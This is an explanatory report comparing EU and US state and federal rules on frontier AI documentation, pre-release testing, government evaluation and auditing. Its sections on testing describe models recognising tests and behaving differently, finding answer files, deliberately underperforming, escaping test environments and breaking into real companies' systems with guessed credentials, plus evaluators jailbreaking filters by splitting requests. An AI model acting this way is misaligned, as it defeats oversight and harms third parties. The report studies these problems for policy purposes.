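The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell a rights holder on request whether they scraped and used content from a particular domain. Making this compulsory would meet much of the photographer's need with little harm to the developer, because a yes or no about one website reveals almost nothing about the overall mix of training data. A competitor could try to reconstruct the list of websites by sending thousands of requests, but the developer could require proof that the person asking owns the rights. The case for secrecy is much stronger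 for the proportions and filtering methods, which rights holders rarely need to find out whether someone used their work.

### Safety frameworks and transparency reports in the US states

The state laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, what protections it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight.

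The law leaves the substance of the framework to the developer. The developer must describe its capability thresholds, but the state doesn't set them or require any particular test. Once the developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it. This gives the document some force, but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

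Frontier developers must publish the transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover the model's languages, uses, restrictions and types of output, and give a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the steps they took under the framework, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company may include all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

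Developers in California may redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Illinois has similar rules for its transparency reports. A reader can see that a passage is missing but cannot judge whether the company needed to remove it.

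The three laws are close enough that a company can write one framework for all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. The differences are mostly in timing and detail:

- New York excludes accredited universities that are doing academic research.
- In Illinois the duty to publish a framework starts a year later than the duty to publish transparency reports. During 2027, the reports will summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, although California does.
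- Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make the developer's statements easier to verify.

### Signing the Code of Practice

Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet the AI Act, but following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. A European harmonised standard would have a stronger effect, because a developer that followed it would be legally presumed to comply. The Code serves as an interim measure until standards bodies produce one.

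The practical benefit of signing the Code is simpler supervision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Developers that rely on their own methods can justify them with a point-by-point comparison to the Code, but they may receive more requests for information and model access. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

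In September 2026, the European Commission page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Alibaba, whose Qwen models have public weights, is not on the list.

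Meta refused to sign the European Commission's AI Code, though it must still comply with the AI Act. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported that Meta said signing would hold back new products and described Europe as "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google signed despite similar concerns about innovation. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. That overstates the pressure, since Meta stayed out and any signatory can withdraw, but a company that refuses does take on extra paperwork.

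### The documents due for one release

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has signed the whole Code, and on 1 March 2027 it releases the model in the EU and throughout the United States. Because it has no office in the EU, it must appoint a representative there before the release, as the European Commission explains. Apart from the safety documents required by the Code's third chapter, it must provide the following.

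| Document | Reader | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | European Commission | Within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that the model will pass it |
| Technical documentation | AI Office, and national authorities through it | Ready by 1 March 2027; handed over by the date in any request |
| Downstream documentation | Companies building on the model | 1 March 2027; answers to further questions normally within 14 days |
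| Copyright policy | Company staff; a public summary is optional | In place by 1 March 2027 |
| Summary of training content | Public | 1 March 2027; updates at least every six months if training on new data continues |
| Safety framework | Public | Already due in California and New York; 1 January 2028 in Illinois |
| Transparency report | Public | 1 March 2027 in all three states |
| Summary of risks from internal use | The responsible agency in each state | Normally every three months |
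| Disclosure statement | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | On file before the company operates the model in Illinois; renewed every year |
| Training-data documentation under AB 2013 | Public | Before Californians can use the system |

One system card can contain the transparency reports for both California and Illinois, and the company can reuse facts from its EU training summary in the documentation for California's AB 2013. It cannot publish the AB 2013 documentation as its EU summary, because the EU summary must follow the Commission's template. If the company also runs a chatbot on the model, separate EU rules on marking and labelling AI-generated content apply (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

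## What testing must happen before release?

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that directly requires developers to test their models. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to write a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of what they did. These duties are easy to confuse because a company may meet all of them for one model and describe the work in one system card, but they set very different standards. A developer with a duty to test breaks the law if its tests are too weak. A developer that only has to follow its own plan can comply even if the plan is weak, and one that only has to report its testing can comply even if it did very little, as long as it says so.

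| Law | Duty to test | Duty to follow its own plan | Duty to say what testing it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for every model with systemic risk | Only through the Code's safety chapter, for companies that sign it | To the AI Office; signatories publish a summary where necessary |
| California SB 53 | No tests specified | Large developers, since 1 January 2026 | Large developers, in public, since 1 January 2026 |
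| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No tests specified | Large developers, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, in public, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No tests specified | Large developers, from 1 January 2028 | Large developers, in public, from 1 January 2027 |

The duties in the three state rows don't apply to frontier developers below the revenue threshold. A start-up could therefore release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in California without testing it for catastrophic risk, as long as it made no false or misleading statement about that risk.

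### Article 55 and the Code's safety chapter

According to the European Commission's summary of Article 55, developers must use standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools to evaluate models with systemic risk. They must carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. The article doesn't name a particular test or set a pass mark.

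The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duties in detail. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The chapter begins with the safety framework, in which a company explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards each level of risk requires. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

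A company that notifies the Commission before training starts will usually have to set its criteria before it knows how capable the model is. It can revise them later, but must record what it changed and why. During development it runs quick, often automated tests at points it chose in advance, such as after using a certain amount of training compute. Before release it must complete a full assessment.

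### Identifying risks and setting tiers

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health, fundamental rights or democratic processes. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Racial bias that small models show just as often would therefore be hard to include, even though the chapter lists discrimination among the risks to consider. For each risk they identify, signatories write scenarios describing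 how the harm could come about.

The company then divides each of the four main risks into levels, or tiers, based on what the model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit an unknown software flaw without help. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its existing models.

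Under the Code, developers set their own tiers. Although the Code imposes a duty to test and the state laws a duty to plan, both let the developer decide how much capability is too much. But a signatory to the Code must justify its tiers to the AI Office and cover all four main risks.

### Evaluating the model

Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art evaluations, a standard that rises as methods improve. The chapter's examples include question sets and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities nobody thought to look for.

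Much of the chapter's technical appendix is about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. Signatories must therefore put at least as much skill into drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers in their scenarios could. They must also test the model with the tools it will have in use, such as a web browser or the ability to run code.

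Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need adequate computing power and enough time, which under the chapter means at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Evaluators test the safeguards separately, including by trying to trick the model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse (jailbreaking) or by fine-tuning it to remove its refusals.

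The company uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate in numbers or with a label such as "moderate". Two companies with the same test results could therefore reach different conclusions without either breaking the Code.

### Deciding whether to release

The company compares its findings with its tiers and adds a safety margin, which must allow for later improvements to the model, abilities the tests missed, and safeguards that users get around. If the risk is still acceptable, the company may proceed. Otherwise, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same rule applies to continued development and internal use.

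The safeguards can include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, blocking certain requests and answers, training the model to refuse, or giving access only to vetted users at first. They must suit the way the company plans to release the model, especially if it plans to publish the weights. The company must also protect unreleased weights from theft. At a minimum, it must plan for outside attackers as capable as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

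None of the state laws has an equivalent to this rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk. The rule's weakness is that a company judges its own product by criteria it wrote, while under pressure to release before its competitors. To limit this conflict of interest, the chapter requires companies to have a senior executive who isn't responsible for research or products oversee risk management, or to make an equivalent arrangement.

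### The model report

The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a model report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It includes all relevant test results, how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The examples let the AI Office check, for instance, whether a model scored low on a chemistry test because it lacks the knowledge or because it refused to answer.

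The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly supplies an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office may therefore see the test results only after the public has the model, and the chapter doesn't require the company to wait for approval. The company normally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

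Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The state laws are stricter on public reporting, since they require every large developer to publish a summary with each new frontier model.

### Outside evaluators and similarly safe models

Signatories must also have outside evaluators test the model before release. These evaluators must be financially independent of the company and outside its control, with expertise in the risk and in testing models. The company must give them the same quality of access, information and time as its own teams get. It can't store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train the model to pass later tests.

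One of the two exceptions lets a company go ahead without qualified evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could become important if many companies want the same few biosecurity specialists.

A company can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. It makes the comparison separately for each risk and must show that:

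- the new model creates no materially different risk scenario;
- its scores on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- no other known difference would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies is also exempt from the public summary and, if it qualifies for every identified risk, from the six-monthly update. These exemptions make sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the company has already tested thoroughly. The rule for choosing the reference model is harder to defend. A company can use any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, even one that never went through the full assessment, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If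 the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

### Testing plans in the three states

California's statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, but lets the developer choose the thresholds and tests. The developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators but doesn't have to hire any.

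New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A California developer could more easily argue that a page of general principles is enough. In New York, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. Illinois has the same core requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

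The original RAISE Act went further by prohibiting large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour. The March 2026 amendments removed this ban, as the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and the replacement text contains no version of it. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement like the one in Illinois, but the statement covers ownership and contacts, not the model's safety.

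The amendments also removed a clause that counted models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models, so New York's law no longer covers distilled models below the compute threshold.

As a result, no state can stop a release under these laws simply because the model is too dangerous. For example, a developer's framework might allow it to release a model that reaches its highest biological threshold if the chief executive approves. The developer complies if it follows this procedure and reports it honestly. The laws depend heavily on pressure from customers, investors and critics, who can read the framework and object.

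### An example: help with biological weapons

The following example traces one risk through the Code. The developer, its tiers and its results are invented.

The developer defines two tiers. A model reaches the lower tier if it gives people without laboratory training substantial help in producing a known pathogen, and the higher tier if it helps experts design a new one. In the main scenario, someone with no training asks a chatbot for help over several weeks. The developer decides in advance that it will release a lower-tier model only with strong safeguards and won't release a higher-tier one.

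The model first scores about as well as trained biologists on a set of specialist questions. This shows that it contains specialist knowledge, but not that a beginner could use that knowledge. So the developer recruits 120 beginners for an uplift study and gives them a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Half use the internet alone, and the other half also use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Six of the 60 people with only the internet succeed, compared with 12 of the 60 who also have the model.

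The success rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, but the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, so the model might give no help at all or a great deal. Under the Code's safety margin, the developer treats the lower tier as reached because the study can't rule out substantial help. If the developer required proof of danger instead, it would treat the model as below that tier. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies faced this situation in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

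The developer now trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers. Outside evaluators try to get past both. They succeed by splitting a request into many innocent-looking questions, so the developer changes the filter to examine whole conversations and has the evaluators try again. When they no longer get useful help, the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable, releases the model on its own servers and sends the AI Office its report. The developer couldn't rely on the filter if it published the weights, because anyone running the model could leave the filter out.

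California's law would require the uplift study only if the developer had promised one in its framework. If the developer had promised only "appropriate evaluations", it might be able to stop after the specialist questions. The states' definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can rely on this exclusion by pointing to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot provides them.

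### Internal use before release

A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write software or run experiments. A model that works on the company's own systems can do damage there even if no customer ever uses it.

The state laws require a large developer's framework to cover internal use. The developer must review assessments and safeguards before it releases a model, and also before it uses one "extensively" itself. Neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so a developer has some freedom to decide when a trial has become extensive use.

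Developers send the states summaries of "any assessment" they have made of the risks from internal use, so the summaries' value depends on how much assessment the framework calls for. California lets a developer replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by telling the state in writing, but in New York the regulator must agree. New York also exempts the summaries from its public-records law.

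The transparency report is due later, when the developer deploys the model. According to the text of California's law in AGORA, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. An outside laboratory can therefore test an unreleased model before the report is due.

In the EU, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to maintain its public chatbot might meet the first condition. One that uses the model only for research would probably meet neither, so that use would not trigger duties under Article 55. The Code goes further, because signatories commit to assessing risks throughout development.

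### Does the AI Act cover models still being tested?

Pre-release testing became a practical question in summer 2026, when models from several developers escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 29 August, the AI Office sent developers of some of the most advanced models questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

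Some legal experts argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market, not to those still in testing. In autumn 2026 a Commission official partly agreed, Punto Informatico reported. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act will apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official's example was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

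The experts' reading fits the Act's wording more naturally. A developer places a model on the market by making it available there, and a developer whose model escapes from a test hasn't offered it to anyone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also said while defending the Act in Dublin on 14 October that it covers advanced models "placed on the European market", according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026). The Commission can answer that Article 55 covers risks from development, and that its guidelines already treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a test that goes wrong is not obviously the kind of internal use the guidelines describe.

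Even if the Commission's interpretation is correct, it is awkward, because the duty to assess the model and contain its risks would begin only once the model had escaped. The Code's security measures apply earlier, and include isolating models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. But signatories use the Code to show compliance with the Act, so if the Act doesn't apply to a model under test, the Commission would have difficulty penalising a signatory for breaking this part of the Code.

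### What pre-release tests miss

Reliable testing before release has become harder, according to Bengio and colleagues, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. For example, a model might detect that the company in a hacking exercise has an implausible name and no customers, and then behave more cautiously than it would on a real network. It might also find the file with the expected answers and get a high score without doing the task. In either case, the result is a poor guide to what the model will do after release, and dangerous abilities could go undetected.

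The Code addresses part of this problem. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, and must show that their results hold outside the test environment. They can give evaluators access to a model's written reasoning, which may reveal that it has recognised that it is being tested. These requirements make careless testing harder to excuse, but no existing technique can establish that testing has revealed all of a model's capabilities.

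A test also measures the model at one point in time, with a particular set of tools. Further training, or more computing time for each answer, can make a model more dangerous after it has passed. If the company makes such a change deliberately, the Code requires a new assessment before release. If a customer connects the model to new tools, the company has to notice the change before it can reassess the model.

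Tests before release can miss rare failures because they cover far fewer conversations than public use does. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. The same model would fail about 100 times in 100 million conversations with the public. If all 10,000 test conversations are free of failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Red-teaming helps because testers look for the worst cases instead of sampling ordinary ones, but the result depends on their skill and imagination.

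The summer's incidents showed that testing can cause harm. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model broke into three real companies' systems while Google was testing its cybersecurity skills. The model had used information from the internet and guessed login credentials. Google said the model had treated the credentials as within the scope of the test.

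Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that developers may need to test new models first in sandboxes with no network connection, according to Al Jadeed's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بكوارث أمنية كبرى.. وتحذير من العامين المقبلين!*. Isolation would have prevented this kind of break-in, but it makes the test less like real use and so easier for the model to detect. Developers would probably need to start in isolation and add realistic conditions gradually, which takes time. Virkkunen said in Dublin that, because of intense global competition, companies don't seem to be giving testing enough time or resources.

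## Who checks the developer's claims?

Regulators and the public learn most of what they know about a model from the company that trained it. The AI Office can notice that a compute figure doesn't fit the number of chips, and a careful reader can notice that a system card omits a risk. Neither can tell from the documents alone whether the developer ran a test properly or at all.

Governments now have three ways to check a developer's claims. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, US federal agencies test models that developers submit voluntarily, and Illinois will require large developers to hire a private auditor.

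Testing a model and auditing its developer can lead to opposite conclusions. If a developer follows every step of its safety framework, but its tests are too easy to reveal that the model can write working malware, an auditor who compares the company's records with the framework will find nothing wrong. An evaluator who runs the model may discover that ability. If another developer skips a promised review of a harmless model, the auditor will find a breach even though the evaluator finds no problem with the model.

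| Check | Who carries it out | Can the developer refuse? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation under the EU AI Act | AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | No; refusal can lead to a fine | When the Act's grounds for an evaluation exist |
| CAISI agreements | US Commerce Department, with other agencies | Yes | Before and after release |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | National Security Agency and other agencies | Yes | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
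| White House accord | Auditor the company hires | Yes | Companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor the company hires | No, for large developers | Every year from 1 January 2028 |

### When the AI Office can evaluate a model

*Article 92* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. The Office can check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also investigate EU-level risks from a model with systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

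The AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate compliance only if it has first asked the developer for documents and the response doesn't settle whether the developer complies. Before demanding access, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards. The questions it sent to developers in August 2026 were part of the information-gathering stage, before any demand for access.

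A formal request for access must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. The AI Act says little about what the access should consist of. The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

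### What access the Commission can demand

The regulation lists several kinds of access, and each lets evaluators answer a different question:

- Through an API, they can send the model requests and see what an ordinary customer could get out of it.
- With the weights, they can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and measure what it is capable of underneath.
- With the source code, they can check how the developer's software handles requests and answers.
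- With the hosting infrastructure, they can check whether the filters and monitoring that the developer described are actually running.
- They can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is working, for example to alter what it has stored about a task and see how it reacts.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the list of access levels is not exhaustive. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a complaint about missing documentation would hardly justify a demand for the weights. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

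The Commission can also set a minimum speed for access to the model. A slow connection could ruin an evaluation even if the developer never refused access. If the developer allowed one answer a minute, 100,000 test questions would take almost ten weeks.

The Commission may require a developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that saw the questions in its logs could train its next version to answer them well, or work out what the Commission suspected. But logs also help a company detect theft and misuse. If evaluators have access to unreleased weights and nobody records what they do, a leak would be harder to trace. The Commission will probably have to keep its own secure record.

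Evaluators need much less help with an open-weight model because they can download it and test it without asking anyone. They would still need the developer's cooperation to examine training code or unpublished versions of the model.

### How the Commission chooses outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally finds them through a public call with selection criteria, and it can keep a list of people who qualified and appoint from it later without another call. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or buy expertise under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

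When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with the developer or any of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before. Experts sign a declaration of interests and must keep what they learn confidential. The developer may object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission can end an appointment if the expert's independence or security is inadequate.

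The regulation requires the Commission to take these contracts into account but doesn't make them an automatic bar. A strict bar would be simpler, but it would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned by working for the companies that build them.

Outside experts can only partly make up for a small staff. Someone at the AI Office still has to decide which models to examine, write the request, and judge whether the results show a breach. The scientific panel, which could supply some of the experts, is only getting started. The Commission almost certainly lacks the capacity to make full use of its legal right of access.

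### Voluntary testing by CAISI

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements in 2024, under President Biden, when CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

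Government evaluators can test a model before and after its public release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, adds that they can work in classified environments and bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. This gives them an advantage over private evaluators. Evaluators can better judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work if they know how real weapons programmes solved the same problem, and much of that knowledge is secret.

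Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Microsoft also agreed to develop shared datasets and testing methods with government scientists, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This shows that developers do give CAISI their models, but it is weak evidence of how well CAISI tests them. The announcement did not include test designs or scores, so outsiders could not tell how long a typical evaluation took or whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

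CAISI also has a weak position within the government. It has no permanent legal standing, and bills to give it that standing had not passed when the agreements were announced. Its director, Chris Fall, replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

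A private auditor needs to be independent of the developer, and a government tester also needs some distance from politicians who are quarrelling with that developer. CAISI has little protection from such political pressure. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls CAISI a "bit player" in the current debates and contrasts it with Britain's larger testing institute.

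### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June gives the central role in its voluntary reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only one of the bodies the agencies must consult.

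A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days of early access, and they jointly choose which "trusted partners" get the model next. These might include power grid operators or banks, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have access to it.

Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between officials concerned with national security and those opposed to regulation. Even the full 30 days contain only 20 to 22 weekdays, barely enough for the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice gives evaluators for most risks. The public may wait longer than 30 days for the model, because the period ends when the trusted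 partners get access.

The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone culture a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order authorises no mandatory licence, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment and notes how much administrative structure it creates for a voluntary scheme.

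### A framework that only some companies have seen

The agencies had 60 days to design the scheme with developers. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The White House briefed companies the next day. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present.

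Attending a briefing doesn't commit a company to anything. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the group as companies that "may choose" to take part. Firms that weren't invited couldn't find out what they would be agreeing to, and people familiar with the meeting told Semafor that such firms might stay out for that reason. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear which organisations would count as trusted partners, or whether any foreign government could be one.

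Open-weight models were exempt in August. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering including these models. Early access would arguably matter most for them, since nobody can recall them. A voluntary scheme that starts with American companies would still miss open-weight models from Chinese developers.

The secrecy drew objections from both supporters and opponents of stronger AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, wrote that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (quoted in Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains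 hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. That month a coalition asked for its release so that Congress could use it when writing legislation (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The evidence doesn't fully support Thierer's charge. The order rules out a licensing requirement, and a developer that ignores the scheme breaks no law. But a company that sells to the government may not feel free to ignore it, and nobody outside the meetings can check how much pressure officials apply.

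The benchmark tasks have to stay secret so that developers can't train on them, but the rules of the scheme can be public. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American process with the AI Act, whose criteria for its highest risk class are public. The White House could publish who may take part, how officials protect a developer's secrets and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test questions.

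### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House also turned to private auditors. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page accord that commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord doesn't call for legislation now, but says it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

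Sanger reports that the companies also agreed to have outside experts work inside the development process, with the power to raise the alarm. That would be a significant addition to the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from many of the same firms in 2023. These experts might hear about a failed test that nobody wrote down, which an annual auditor relying on the company's records could miss.

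The accord lets the companies choose their auditors and testing methods. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust problems, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

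On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need to develop standards for auditing the controls, as Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported. The auditors are therefore due to start a month before the minimum standards are due, and before anyone has agreed how to audit the controls.

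### The compulsory audit in Illinois

In Illinois a large frontier developer will have no choice. From 1 January 2028 it must hire an independent auditor every year.

The duty to follow a safety framework begins on the same day. Illinois sets no tests of its own, so the most obvious standard for auditing a developer is the developer's own framework. A precise promise, such as 20 business days of outside testing for every new model, is easy to check and embarrassing to break, while a vague one gives an auditor little to check. The audit could therefore push companies to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them.

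The developer also hires and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing. An auditor who depends on one large client has a reason to be lenient. Independence rules can reduce this problem. California has the most detailed independence rules for AI auditors of any state, but it does not require anyone to hire an auditor.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. Under one of them, AB 1405, only auditors registered with the state may carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past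 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

The audit report must include:

- its scope, objectives and results, with supporting documentation;
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards;
- any deficiencies and how the company is to correct them;
- the limitations of the audit;
- a signed and dated statement on compliance.

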